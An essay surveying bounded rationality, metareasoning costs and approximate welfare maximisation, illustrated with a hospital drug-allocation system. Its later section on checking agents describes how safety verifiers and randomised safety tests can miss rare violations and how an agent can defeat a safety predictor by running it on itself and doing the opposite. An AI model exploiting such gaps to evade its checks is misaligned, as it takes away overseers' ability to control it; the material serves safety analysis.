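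I. J. Good proposed in 1971 that a rational agent maximises expected utility after taking the costs of deliberation into account, which he called type II rationality. But working out the best amount of deliberation also takes deliberation. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) formalises this problem. The agent maximises U(π) − C(π) over all policies π, where U(π) is the utility of π and C(π) is the cost of evaluating π. But this is again maximising a function, U′ = U − C, and evaluating U′ has a cost C′ that the agent has left out. Subtracting C′ gives another function with another cost, and so on without end. The new problems also tend to be harder than the old ones.

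Lipman argues that the regress does not lead to paradox. In his example, an agent can take either $100 or a sum that is $0 if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it is not. The agent can read the number, which determines the answer, but until it does the calculation it has to treat both answers as possible, even though one is logically impossible. A computation then works like an observation that rules out some of the possibilities, so the average in the formula has a meaning even when the agent learns nothing new about the outside world.

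The agent's options now include calculating the answer, approximating it, or buying a book of algorithms. It may be unsure how well each of these would work, which adds further options for finding out. Lipman proves that if a theorist keeps enlarging the set of options in this way, the set eventually stops growing and then contains every way of resolving the agent's uncertainty about its own options. This may take more steps than an ordinary infinite series. Only the theorist goes through these steps; the agent takes whichever option in the final set looks best to it.

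This answers Savage's worry about paradox but gives the gambler no practical help. Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, objects that such vast decision problems have little to do with the ones that limited agents face, since each further level takes much more thought than the last and soon adds little. He also rejects Jon Elster's suggestion that the agent stop at some level and accept anything good enough, because the agent would still have to decide what counts as good enough and where to look first. Thorstad prefers to judge each level separately. Booking a hotel by a quick rule can be a rational way to decide even if it doesn't lead to the best available booking. On this view, a choice of method can be rational even if the agent never worked out a justification for it.

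Ortega and colleagues avoid the regress by having something outside the agent end the deliberation. The agent tries to maximise U and keeps its best answer so far, without knowing when it will have to stop. An observer could describe the result as a compromise between utility and effort, although the agent never calculated the cost of its effort. The compromise maximises

Σₓ P(x) × U(x) − (1/α) × Σₓ P(x) × log(P(x)/Q(x)).

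Q(x) is the probability that the agent would choose x before it deliberates, and P(x) is the probability afterwards. The second sum measures how much deliberation has changed these probabilities, and a larger α reduces the penalty for changing them. If the agent is initially equally likely to choose an allocation worth 80 or one worth 75, after deliberation it chooses the better one 62 per cent of the time when α is 0.1 and 99 per cent when α is 1.

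The formula treats deliberation as a random search. Finding one of the best 1 per cent of options takes 100 draws on average, whether there are thousands of options or 30 million. Finding one of the best 0.01 per cent takes 10,000. The formula's cost term grows with the logarithm of the number of draws, so it only doubles for the longer search. This may be reasonable for an agent that can examine many options at once. If patients wait while the system examines one option after another, the longer search makes them wait a hundred times as long.

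### How hard it is to choose the right computations

An agent with a fixed deadline has a simpler problem, because it only has to divide up its available time. Conitzer and Sandholm proved in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* (2003) that this can still be intractable. In their example, a newspaper company must plan its delivery routes in three cities by 5 a.m. A program can improve each city's default route, and the company knows exactly how much it would save for any amount of computing time. With five hours of computing, the company can save at most 2.5 units, for instance by spending three hours on the first city and two on the second. With six hours, the best plan is to spend all of them on the third city, which saves 4 units.

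Deciding whether some division of the time reaches a given total is NP-complete. The proof uses problems that yield nothing until the program has worked on them for a while. Each is like an item in the knapsack problem, with the start-up time as its size and the saving as its value. This kind of hardness is often manageable in practice. A planner that counts time in whole minutes can take the problems one at a time and store the best total for every number of minutes. For forty hospitals and five hours, this takes about 1.8 million additions.

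The planner's problem is also easy if returns diminish from the start (the curves are concave), because the planner can give each extra minute to whichever problem gains most from it. Conitzer and Sandholm point out that returns usually diminish, but not throughout. Many programs need time to set up, and a program that has stopped making progress may start improving again when it switches to a different kind of search.

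The problem is harder when the agent does not know what its computations will reveal. Suppose a robot can dig at one of three sites. It has a 1 in 8 chance of finding gold worth 5 at the first, a 1 in 2 chance of silver worth 3 at the second, and a 1 in 2 chance of copper worth 2 at the third. Not digging is worth 1. Testing for silver takes three hours and the other tests take two each, but the robot has only five hours. The best plan is to test for silver first, then for gold if there is silver and for copper if there is not. This raises the expected value from 1.5 to about 2.28. With many options, choosing which to examine first is NP-hard, even if each option needs at most one test and can only be worth −1, 0 or 1.

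The agent may also have to choose tests to find out what situation it is in. Suppose a doctor can safely treat a patient only if she is certain of the diagnosis, and each test rules out some of the other illnesses. She needs a set of tests that together rule out all of them. Finding a small enough set is the set cover problem, which is NP-hard. If the same illness can produce different test results by chance, the best next test depends on the results so far, and the problem becomes PSPACE-hard.

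Choosing the most useful test at each point does not always produce the best plan. Conitzer and Sandholm describe a robot at the edge of a gap that may be a staircase, a hole or a canyon. If it has time for only one test, it should check whether it is inside a building. If it has time for two, it should start by dropping something into the gap and listening. That plan has an expected payoff of 5/12, compared with 1/3 if the robot starts by checking for a building.

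These are worst-case results, and Conitzer and Sandholm do not present them as an argument against metareasoning. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lin et al., 2015) contains a result that looks more encouraging at first. It considers an agent with a single planning program for a Markov decision process. At every step, the agent either runs the program a little longer or acts on the best plan so far, while the world keeps changing. A Mars rover faces this choice when a sandstorm is approaching.

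To decide perfectly when to think, the agent has to consider every combination of a world state and a state of its planning program. If the world has 1,000 states and the program runs for a million steps, there are up to a billion combinations. That is only polynomially larger than the original problem, so perfect metareasoning takes polynomial time if the planning program does. This doesn't contradict Conitzer and Sandholm, whose agents choose among many computations and so face exponentially many combinations.

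Lin and colleagues nevertheless call optimal metareasoning "utterly impractical". It takes appreciably more computation than solving the planning problem. They set it up by running the planning program to the end, by which time the agent already has its plan. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (Sezener, 2018) concludes that an agent with a good planning program will often do worse with perfect metareasoning than with none, because it reaches the same solution after more computation. Some metareasoning can still be better than either extreme. Sezener compares this with training a neural network, where many quick, rough adjustments usually work better than a few exact ones.

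### Choosing the program in advance

Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), stop the regress by having the designer choose how the agent thinks. They argue that the usual standards of rationality are either impossible for a real program to meet or useless even when met. For example, a chess program that is certain to find the right move may take 10⁵⁰ times too long. Good's type II rationality requires the best deliberation in each individual decision, but finding it may take an extremely large amount of computation. Russell and Subramanian instead call an agent bounded-optimal if no other program its machine can run would do better in its intended environment.

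Suppose a designer can install one of three programs in the hospitals. The table shows how many years of healthy life each would produce in a typical week, before and after subtracting the years lost to delay.

| Program | Running time | No cost of delay | 0.5 years per hour | 4 years per hour | 10 years per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank patients by benefit | a few seconds | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
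| Approximate the best group | 1 hour | 97 | 96.5 | 93 | 87 |
| Find the exact best group | 5 hours | 100 | 97.5 | 80 | 50 |

If an hour of delay loses 4 years, the designer should install the approximation, so that the system never has to calculate whether its thinking is worthwhile. The designer's analysis takes time too, but forty hospitals that decide once a week will use the result 2,080 times a year. However, the choice is only as good as the designer's forecast. If an epidemic raises the loss to 10 years per hour, the simple ranking becomes the best program.

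Finding the best program is also a difficult optimisation problem. For identical copies, it includes finding the ex ante optimal policy, which is NP-hard. Russell and Subramanian show how to solve it for a simple class of machines and illustrate their method with an automated mail-sorting facility. They also propose a weaker standard, which a program meets if it matches the best one when run on a machine faster by some constant factor.

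This standard is useful when nobody knows the deadline. A system can run versions of its program with time limits of one second, two seconds, four seconds and so on, and keep the latest result. After the first second, the longest completed run always accounts for more than a quarter of the elapsed time, so a machine four times as fast makes up for not knowing the deadline.

### Looking one computation ahead, or learning when to stop

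An agent that has to adapt its thinking to each case can treat its next computation as its last. It calculates the VOC of each available computation, runs the one with the highest VOC if that VOC is positive, and then repeats the process. Lin and colleagues use this approach in their practical algorithms. The approach is optimal if each computation helps less than the one before, but otherwise it can stop too early.

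*Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017) describes an emergency manager who uses simulations to decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado. Evacuating a city costs 1 unit, and failing to evacuate one that the tornado hits costs 20. Each city starts with a 10 per cent chance of a hit, so staying has an expected cost of 2 and the manager would evacuate. One reassuring simulation lowers the chance to 5 per cent and the expected cost of staying to 1, which is still no better than evacuating. A single simulation therefore cannot improve the decision, and a manager who looks only one step ahead would see no benefit in running it. Two simulations are both reassuring 85.5 per cent of the time, and the expected cost of staying then falls to 0.67, so running two saves about 0.29 units on average.

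Callaway and colleagues let a program learn when to stop computing. Ignoring costs, the best series of computations is worth at least as much as a single computation and no more than perfect information. Both limits are much easier to estimate than the value itself. The program takes a weighted average of them, subtracts an estimate of the cost, and learns the weights by practising on many problems.

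In one test, the program could examine two to five uncertain options before choosing one. Its average score, after deductions for thinking, was 0.654, or 99.1 per cent of the best possible score. Looking one step ahead scored 0.60, and thinking for as long as possible scored only 0.20. In the tornado problem, the manager had 24 hours, and each simulation took between 15 minutes and 16 hours. Choosing what to simulate next took a few milliseconds. Even when the researchers counted each choice as taking 3.6 seconds, the manager had time for at most one fewer simulation and still made better decisions than by dividing the simulations evenly among the cities.

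These figures exclude training time, which is worthwhile only if similar decisions come up often. Calculating the value of perfect information exactly also takes exponentially longer as the number of unknown facts grows. A learned stopping rule is therefore better suited to allocating a drug every week than to responding in the first week of a new epidemic.

### How reasoning models spend their effort

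Large language models that reason step by step face the same choice, and researchers have trained some of them with a version of the formula. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) describes how De Sabbata and colleagues rewarded a model for how much its reasoning raised the log probability of the right answer, and penalized it for each token (piece of text) it wrote. The model learned to reason briefly about easy problems and at length about hard ones.

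Reasoning models find it harder to divide effort among several problems. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, gave seven of them mathematics exams that stated how many points each question was worth and set one limit on reasoning tokens for the whole exam. The models mostly worked through the questions in order, with a correlation of 0.68 between a question's position and when they worked on it. The correlation between points and effort was between 0 and 0.11. As exams grew from five questions to twenty, the share of questions on which the five smaller models did substantial work fell from 80 to 40 per cent. On twenty-question exams, all seven models scored lower than they did when each question had an equal share of the tokens, by 5 points on average. When asked to plan ahead, the models spread their effort more evenly but did not direct it to the questions worth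 more points.

The exam is a knapsack problem with unknown sizes, so we shouldn't expect perfect answers, but the models did worse than a rule that requires no thought. Fan and colleagues did not test the leading proprietary models. Training may help. In *ROI-Reasoning*, Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2026) teach models to estimate how much thinking a problem will take before they start, and to skip it if it isn't worth attempting. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) describes an agent that explicitly decides which work to do next. This improved results in every matched comparison across four benchmarks and three frontier models.

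Deadlines add to the difficulty because the cases where thinking helps most may also take the longest. In *Late but Valuable*, Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026) had Claude Haiku 5.5 decide whether to accept or reject simulated laboratory samples. The system rejected a sample if the answer came after 2.1 seconds. The late answers would have been worth about 0.25 more than rejection on average, while those that arrived in time were worth only about 0.05 more. Multiplying the average value of an answer by the share that arrived in time therefore predicted about twice the benefit that the model delivered. A hospital would make the same mistake if it measured the quality and speed of its system separately.

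When an agent can check its answers, it often works well to start at the lowest effort setting and raise it only after an answer fails the check. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compared effort settings in eight models. On tasks that a model solved at every setting, the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. The rule solved at least as many tasks as always using the highest setting, and it cost less for most of the proprietary models. But the rule needs a reliable check, and the hospital system generally has no quick way to find out whether a better allocation exists, so it may be unable to tell whether its first answer failed.

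## Which approximations make the calculation feasible, and what does each give up?

A system that cannot quickly check its answers can still use a method with a proven guarantee, and several such methods are fast enough to be useful. Each guarantee depends on an assumption, such as that distant effects count for little or that each extra course of a drug does less good than the last. Most of the proofs also assume that nothing else depends on the agent's reasoning, so the guarantees can fail when the agent must predict itself.

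### Looking a limited way ahead

The simplest approximation is to ignore everything after the first H periods. Suppose each period yields between 0 and 1 units of welfare and counts g times as much as the period before. The ignored periods then add up to at most

gᴴ + gᴴ⁺¹ + gᴴ⁺² + … = gᴴ / (1 − g),

so the best plan for the first H periods loses no more than this. With g = 0.99 and H = 1,000, the limit is about 0.004 units, out of a possible total of 100.

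This bound comes entirely from the discounting. If a period is a week, g = 0.99 means that a person's welfare ten years from now counts about 0.5% as much as their welfare today.

A planner that does not discount has no such bound, but it could still stop early if the effects of its choice died away. G. E. Moore argued in *Principia Ethica* (1903) that they generally do, because the further off an event is, the more it depends on circumstances that are the same whichever action we choose. If two options differ by 8 units in the first week and the difference halves every week, the differences after the tenth week add up to less than 0.02 units.

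Philosophers who worry about cluelessness reply that small effects often grow. *The Cluelessness Objection* (Chappell, 2023) describes how driving somewhere delays other people's journeys by a few seconds, which eventually changes when some couple conceives. A different child is then born, whose choices affect further births. Hilary Greaves argues that a planner can ignore random effects of this kind because they are as likely to be good as bad, so they cancel out in expectation. She finds cases like preventing child deaths from malaria harder. This may lead to a permanently larger population, and there are reasons to think that good and reasons to think it bad, with no obvious way to weigh them. Chappell suggests relying on the effects we can foresee until somebody offers a better estimate. That may justify acting on a short-horizon calculation, but it puts no limit on how wrong the calculation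 could be.

A fixed horizon helps with self-prediction. In *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, Wolpert and Tumer (1999) note that whether an action is optimal now can depend on later actions, which should also be optimal given the actions after them, and so on without end. With a fixed horizon, there are no actions to predict after the last step, so a planner can start there and work backward. A finite horizon can also make questions about groups easier. According to *Verifying Equilibria in Finite-Horizon Probabilistic Concurrent Game Systems* (2025), deciding whether a probabilistic concurrent game system has an equilibrium is trivial when the horizon is finite but a long-standing open problem when it is infinite.

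A real agent, however, keeps acting past its horizon and usually plans again every week with the horizon moved forward. Suppose the hospital system plans ten weeks ahead and adds 10 units to a plan's score if an emergency reserve exists at the end. Building the reserve subtracts 1 unit, discounted by 1 per cent for each week of delay, so the highest-scoring plan builds it in the tenth week. A week later the horizon has moved, and the system again schedules the reserve for the last week of its new plan. Much like the agent in the procrastination paradox, the system never builds the reserve, and every week its plan contains a false prediction about its own behaviour. Keeping the same end date until the plan is complete would prevent this.

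### Sampling possible futures

Even a one-week forecast can involve more states than any program could list. In *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2001) showed that a planner can do well by examining only a few of them. Their algorithm needs a simulator, a program that takes a state and an action and returns the immediate reward and a randomly drawn next state. The algorithm simulates each of k actions C times from the present state, then does the same from every resulting state, down to a depth of H steps. It then works backward, averaging over the samples for each action and keeping the best action at each state.

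A small sample can give a good estimate of the average value, which is all the planner needs, even though it may poorly represent the full range of what could happen next. The amount of computation is about (kC)ᴴ, where k is the number of options, C is the number of samples of each, and H is the depth of the tree. It does not depend on the number of possible states of the world. With five options and ten samples of each, the tree has 125,000 branches at a depth of three weeks and about 10¹⁷ at ten weeks.

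Kearns and colleagues prove that the algorithm gets within any chosen error of the best discounted welfare, but the guarantee requires enormous trees. Suppose there are two options, each week counts 10 per cent less than the one before, and the planner accepts a total loss equal to one good week. Their formulas require a depth of 79 weeks and about 55 billion samples of each option at every point, giving more than 10⁸⁷⁰ branches. The hospitals have only about 10³⁶¹ states, so the guaranteed version takes more computation than listing every state. Practical planners use far smaller trees and give up the guarantee. Kearns and colleagues suggest taking fewer samples at greater depths, merging branches that reach the same state, and starting from a rough estimate of the value at the end of each branch.

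No planner that knows the world only through a simulator can avoid exponential growth in computation in general. Suppose each week offers two options, every sequence of choices leads to a different state, and only one final state has any value. A planner looking 52 weeks ahead has to search for that state among about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ candidates.

The growth can be much slower if different choices often lead to similar states. *Graph Sparse Sampling* (Lev-Yehudi and Indelman, 2026) describes a planner that draws one set of possible states for each week and uses it to evaluate every option, giving more weight to the states that option makes more likely. With 500 shared states a week, five options and ten weeks, this takes about 12.5 million comparisons. The number of samples needed for a given accuracy grows roughly as the fifth power of the horizon, so doubling the horizon requires about 32 times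 as many. In a simulated steering task, the planner took at most 0.7 seconds per decision and did at least about as well as tree-based planners that had up to a second.

This guarantee requires every option to overlap enough with the forecast that supplies the shared states. Suppose that forecast gives each of 1,200 patients an even chance of recovery, and one option raises each chance to 60 per cent. The outcome in which everyone recovers is 1.2¹²⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁵, times as likely under that option as under the forecast, and the required number of samples grows with the square of this ratio. A better forecast could reduce the ratio, but it would have to overlap with all the options at once. Lev-Yehudi and Indelman have removed the exponential dependence on time, but the required number of samples can still grow exponentially with the number of patients.

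Sampling handles an agent's predictions of itself well, because the guarantee of Kearns and colleagues applies to an agent that reruns the algorithm at every step, and so allows for errors in its later decisions. Other people are harder to include. *Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty* (2025) points out that sparse sampling assumes known probabilities for what follows each action. If the managers respond to the system by running a copy of it, an accurate simulator has to run that copy too, which leads back to the endless regress of mutual simulation. The designer can avoid this by using a simple model of the managers' past behaviour, but the model will be wrong if their behaviour changes. *Fast Planning in Stochastic Games* extends the method to several players who each look for a best reply, but the computation required is still exponential in the horizon.

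### Using the structure of the problem

A planner may not need to sample if the welfare function splits into local parts. Suppose the forty hospitals stand in a row, each can either keep or send its spare stock, and total welfare is a sum of parts that each depend on two neighbouring hospitals. For each option at hospital 2, a program finds the best option at hospital 1 and stores the result. It then does the same for hospitals 3 and 2, and continues along the row. There are 39 neighbouring pairs with four combinations each, so the program evaluates 156 combinations instead of about 1.1 trillion joint plans. It gives up nothing, because it still finds the best plan.

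The computation required depends on how the parts connect and grows exponentially with treewidth, as in exact forecasting. The problem can be hard even when every part is small. In the earlier 3-SAT example, in which three copies each set a switch, each part of the welfare function involves only three switches, but even finding a good approximation is intractable because the parts overlap in a complicated pattern.

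Simple dependencies also become more complex over time. If a shortage can spread only to neighbouring hospitals each week, one hospital's stock after ten weeks can depend on what 21 hospitals do now. After twenty weeks, it can depend on nearly all of them. A planner can ignore the weaker links, but the loss is small only if effects fade as they spread.

Copies add links between hospitals regardless of distance, and a map of which hospitals physically affect each other would not show them. If hospitals 1 and 40 receive the same input, they must follow the same rule, so the two ends of the row are linked. This only about doubles the work, because the program can solve the row once for each option the two ends could share. But if twenty scattered pairs each share an input, the program may have to track many hospitals at once.

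### Giving each course to whoever gains most

The greedy rule takes the courses one at a time and gives each to the hospital where it adds most to the total, without forecasting the whole allocation. It always achieves at least half of the best possible total if extra courses never do harm and returns diminish, meaning that the good a course does at a hospital never increases as that hospital receives more.

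This follows from comparing the greedy allocation with the best one. The greedy rule places each course where it adds the most at that moment, so the course adds at least as much there as it would have in the hospital that receives it under the best allocation. Because returns diminish, the course would add no more in that second hospital after the greedy rule has finished. So if each hospital also received its courses from the best allocation, on top of what it already has, the total would at most double. That combined total would be at least as large as the best one, so the greedy total is at least half the best.

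The greedy rule can fall far short of the best plan. Suppose North has one patient, who would gain 10 units from either drug A or drug B, and South has one patient, who would gain 9 units from drug A and nothing from drug B. If the course of drug A arrives first, the greedy rule sends it to North. The course of drug B then has no use, and the total gain is 10. The best plan sends A to South and B to North, for a total of 19.

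If drug B had arrived first, the greedy rule would have found the best plan. *Online submodular welfare maximization* (2012) proves that no fast method can guarantee a better result than the greedy rule when items arrive in the worst possible order and the planner must assign each one immediately. *Online Submodular Welfare Maximization* (2017) shows that when the order is random, the greedy rule guarantees more than half of the best plan's welfare on average.

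A planner that knows all the courses from the start can do better. In 2008 Jan Vondrák gave a method that guarantees 1 − 1/e of the best total, or about 63 per cent. In small steps, it raises the probability of sending each course to the hospital where that course would add most on average, given the probabilities so far. When the probabilities for each course add up to 1, it uses them to draw the allocation at random. The expected total always rises at a rate at least equal to the gap between it and the best total, so at most 1/e of the initial gap, about 37 per cent, remains at the end.

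In the example, both drugs at first look best in North. Once drug B has a 10 per cent probability of going to North, drug A adds no more there than in South, so the rest of A's probability goes to South. In the end, B goes to North for certain and A goes to South with 90 per cent probability. The expected total is 10 + 0.9 × 9 = 18.1, close to the best. Subhash Khot and colleagues had already proved in 2005 that no fast method can guarantee more than 1 − 1/e of the best total in general unless P = NP.

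Both guarantees disappear when benefits come only in combination. Suppose a patient in North gains 100 units from two doses but nothing from one, while South gains 1 unit from each dose. The greedy rule sends both doses to South, for a total of 2 units. Vaccination programmes that must reach a certain share of the population have the same property. Even where returns diminish, half the best result may be a poor one, since the greedy rule guarantees saving only 200 lives when the best allocation would save 400.

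The proof also assumes that the choices are made one after another. Suppose forty hospitals each have a spare course and forty wards each need one, for a gain of 10 units per ward. If all forty copies of the system make the greedy choice at once from the same figures, they all pick the same ward, and the total is 10 instead of 400. Numbering the hospitals solves this. Hospital 1 chooses first, and each later hospital works out all the earlier choices before making its own, so hospital 40 works out thirty-nine. The choices a hospital predicts don't depend on its own, so the predictions come to an end and the guarantee holds again. But every hospital must know its number and have the same figures.

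### Scoring each agent by the difference it makes

When agents learn from experience, the designer has to decide what each one should maximise. Rewarding every agent with total welfare gives them all the right goal, but in a large group an agent can hardly detect its own effect. Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, proposed a difference reward:

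Dᵢ = W(everyone's actions) − W(everyone's actions except agent i's).

The "wonderful life utility" rewards agent i with total welfare minus what total welfare would be without that agent. It is named after the film in which a man sees what his town would be like if he had never lived. Agent i's action does not affect the subtracted term, so if the other agents keep their actions fixed, a change in its action raises its reward exactly when it raises total welfare. *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* notes that this holds for any subtracted term that agent i's action does not affect. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* describes another choice, which compares the agent's action with its average action instead of removing the agent.

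Wolpert and colleagues tested the idea on a bar where each of 168 agents chooses one night a week to visit. A night with x guests is worth x × e^(−x/6), which is highest at six guests. The best arrangement puts six guests on each of six nights and the other 132 on the seventh, which spoils only one night and gives a total of about 13.2.

If each guest's reward is an equal share of its night's value, a guest on the crowded night gets almost nothing but would get 0.31 as the seventh guest on a good night. Guests therefore move until every night is overcrowded. With the difference reward, the same guest would get −0.03 for joining a good night, because a seventh guest slightly lowers that night's value. Its reward for staying is almost zero, so it stays.

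After 2,000 weeks, a typical run with the difference reward had a total of 13.05, compared with 3.25 for equal shares and 6.01 when every agent received the total. Agents that received the total eventually found the best arrangement, but they needed 6,500 weeks, more than thirty times as long as agents with the difference reward. In 2018 Jakob Foerster and colleagues trained teams of units in the video game StarCraft with a similar method, which compared each unit's action with the average of the actions it might have taken. Their teams did better than teams trained with other methods of the same general type.

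A difference reward makes learning faster but does not remove bad equilibria. For example, the two copies that both pick plan B would still have no reason to switch alone. An agent can also work against its own later decisions even when each decision is an attempt to raise total welfare, a possibility that Wolpert and Tumer allow for in *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*.

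When an agent has copies, it is unclear whether the second term of the difference reward should leave out one copy or all of them. Suppose forty copies each decide whether to send a course of treatment to a region that can use 25. Each usable course does 4 units of good, and sending any course costs 1. If all forty send, the total is 100 − 40 = 60. Without one of them, the total would be 100 − 39 = 61. Each copy's difference reward is therefore 60 − 61 = −1, and each learns not to send. If they all stop, the total falls to 0. Leaving out all forty gives a reward of 60 − 0 = 60, which correctly favours sending but no longer separates one copy's effect from the others'.

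Wolpert and colleagues would remove everything that the agent's choice affects, but their theorem covers only changes by one agent at a time. The right term depends on what is being chosen. A designer choosing one rule for all forty copies should remove them all and compare rules. The best rule is to send with a probability of about 0.7, which gives an average total of about 71. If each hospital can instead learn its own rule, removing one hospital at a time works well. With 25 senders, each has a difference reward of 3, and a 26th would have −1, so the hospitals can settle on the best total, 75.

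### Keeping side effects small

An agent that has little effect on most of the world has less to predict. Designers can encourage this by penalising side effects. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) includes such a penalty in a design for agents that stay open to human correction. The designer picks a few features of the world that the agent should leave alone and measures each from 0 to 1. The penalty is the average amount by which an action changes their expected values.

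Suppose the features are a usable emergency reserve, working refrigerated transport and a working off switch. An action that lowers the expected value of the reserve from 0.9 to 0.3 and leaves the other two unchanged has a penalty of 0.6/3 = 0.2. Nayebi weights the penalty so heavily that no success at the task can make up for it. If the task is worth between −1 and 1, and the smallest penalty that matters is 0.2, the penalty's weight must be more than ten times the task's.

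If an AI system is penalised for changing three protected features, such as an emergency reserve, it has to forecast three numbers instead of everyone's welfare, although forecasts from incomplete evidence can still be intractable. The system gives up any large benefit that would disturb those features. It would not use the emergency reserve to stop an epidemic, even if that were clearly best for everyone. The design also measures change against a world that stays as it is, so in a growing epidemic the system would be penalised for changes it did not cause. A designer could instead measure change against a forecast of what would happen if the system did nothing, but that forecast is one of the calculations the penalty was meant to avoid.

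A penalty applied to each agent separately can miss the combined effect of its copies. If each of the forty installations uses 2 per cent of a shared reserve, each change may look negligible, but together they use 80 per cent. Either the system has to measure the effect of its rule across all forty hospitals, or the designer has to give each installation a fixed share of the permitted change.

### Agents that can be checked

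A designer can also limit the agent itself so that a checker can predict its behavior in advance. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, study agents that consist of a language model and tools that run programs. In general, no algorithm can determine whether such an agent will ever run a program from a given dangerous class. Restricting the agent to approved tools does not solve the problem if one of them can run any program the agent writes.

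The problem becomes decidable if there are limits on how long each tool may run, how large its outputs may be, and how much the agent can remember, and if an algorithm can recognise the dangerous programs. Under these limits, the agent has finitely many possible memories, so if it does not stop, it eventually returns to an earlier memory and repeats itself. Franco and Gershenson prove that removing any one of the three limits makes the problem undecidable again.

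Checking can still take an extremely long time. An agent that remembers ten digits might go through all ten billion possible memories and do something dangerous in only one. A tester who can only observe what the agent does in each situation may have to look at 10,000,000,009 situations, including the shorter memories at the start. Reading the agent's program does not make checking easy in general, because the problem is still PSPACE-complete.

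Nayebi argues that a fast randomised test can determine whether an agent has exactly zero probability of violating his safety conditions within a fixed number of steps. But the test runs many simulations and passes the agent if the estimated share of violations is below one quarter, so an agent that causes a disaster in one run out of ten would nearly always pass.

There is probably no fast, reliable test of whether an agent's chance of causing a violation is exactly zero. An agent could set the switches of a 3-SAT problem at random and cause a violation only if they met every condition, so such a test would solve 3-SAT, as would fast exact forecasting. A finite horizon makes safety decidable for agents and surroundings that a program can simulate in full, but fast testing only shows that violations are rare. About 3,000 runs without a violation are enough to conclude with 95 per cent confidence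 that fewer than one run in a thousand ends in one. At that rate, forty hospitals that each decide once a week could still have about two violations a year.

Self-reference defeats safety predictors in the same way that it defeats the checker for new versions of an agent. Franco and Gershenson construct an agent that runs the predictor on itself and does the opposite of the prediction. The agent can't do this if its time limit is too short to run the predictor.

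An agent is easiest to check when it distinguishes very few situations. If the hospital system chose each week's action from a table with a hundred rows, a person could read the whole table and confirm that no row contains a forbidden action. But a hundred rows cannot distinguish most of the situations that hospitals face, so the system would often treat an ordinary shortage and the start of an epidemic alike. More of the forty hospitals would also fall into the same row in any given week, so more copies would make the same choice at once.

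## If the calculation is out of reach, what should the agent follow instead?

An agent that looks up each action in a table follows rules and no longer works out what would be best for everyone. Some critics think it should never have tried, because a moral theory must be usable and intractability makes welfare maximisation unusable. Defenders reply that the theory describes what makes an act right and need not be a method for choosing one. Either way, the agent needs another method. Researchers have tested two candidates: asking what would happen if everyone acted the same way, and estimating what the people affected would agree to.

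### The argument from usability

Critics make a detailed version of their argument against longtermism, the view that protecting people in the far future is among our most important tasks. The first premise is that if a harmful event might happen, a large enough loss would justify costly precautions now. The second is that no loss, however large, justifies costly precautions against an event that will not happen. For example, a collision with Venus would be terrible, but nobody should spend money to prevent one because Venus is not about to leave its orbit.

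The third premise is that there may be no fast algorithm for telling the two kinds of event apart. Given any harmful event and any theory of how events are related, such an algorithm would determine whether the event is possible according to the theory. If the theory is a Bayesian network and "possible" means having a probability above zero, this premise follows from Cooper's theorem. So there may be no fast algorithm that determines, in every case, whether we ought to act. The critics conclude that longtermism may not be able to guide action, which assumes that a principle guides action only if an agent can quickly work out what it recommends in every case.

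A longtermist could object that she needs answers about only a few events, such as nuclear war. The critics reply that how bad an event would be doesn't affect how hard it is to compute its probability. She could also use only networks that science supports. The critics accept this for climate change, where well-tested models agree, but not for extinction caused by AI, for which they see no comparable models.

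Another objection is that she can ignore very improbable events. If no loss exceeds 20 units and every precaution sacrifices at least 1, only events with a probability above 5 per cent can justify a precaution. But finding out whether a probability exceeds 5 per cent is also NP-hard. In the network built from a 3-SAT problem, add a fact that is true if every condition holds or if an independent event with a 5 per cent chance occurs. Its probability exceeds 5 per cent exactly when the 3-SAT problem has a solution.

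The agent might use estimates instead, but the critics reply that precise ones take too long. If sampling takes a minute to get within five percentage points, it takes 174 days to get within a hundredth of a point.

These last two replies prove less than they seem to. In the modified network, the probability may exceed 5 per cent by so little that acting and not acting are almost equally good. If the largest loss is 20 units, an error of one percentage point in the probability can make the agent's choice at most 0.2 units worse. The 174 days of sampling consist of independent runs, so 250,000 computers sharing them could finish in a minute. Precision becomes a serious obstacle when the possible losses are so large that a tiny error matters, or when the agent must take evidence into account in its forecast.

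An agent can maximise expected welfare without knowing whether a probability is exactly zero. An event with a probability of 10⁻³⁰ hardly affects the choice unless the loss is around 10³⁰ units. Critics worry that an agent who treats every event as possible will devote more and more resources to preventing increasingly unlikely disasters. That problem arises when the welfare function puts no upper limit on losses, and even instantaneous calculation wouldn't solve it.

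### Hard problems with easy cases

No fast method can play perfect chess on boards of every size, and the proof does not assume P ≠ NP. Players can still choose moves by aiming to win, and anyone who sees a checkmate in one move knows to play it.

Comparing two options can also be easy even when nobody could calculate the value of either. Suppose two allocations are identical except that one lets ten courses of the drug expire while patients who need them go without. The hospital system can tell which is better without forecasting the next century, because most of what it cannot predict gives it no reason to favour either option.

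People who forecast disasters must also be using tractable models, since otherwise they could not have computed a probability. We need evidence, not Cooper's theorem, to judge whether those models predict well.

The critics are still right about decisions whose effects grow as they spread, which may include the most important ones. A theory that agents can clearly apply to expired stock but not to epidemics is less useful than it first appeared. The argument therefore shows that agents cannot use exact maximisation for every decision, but it does not show that welfare cannot guide them.

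### What makes an act right and how to choose one

R. Eugene Bales answered this kind of objection in 1971 by distinguishing a criterion of rightness, which is an account of what makes an act right, from a decision procedure, which is a method for choosing acts. He argued that utilitarianism could be correct as a criterion even if it made a poor procedure.

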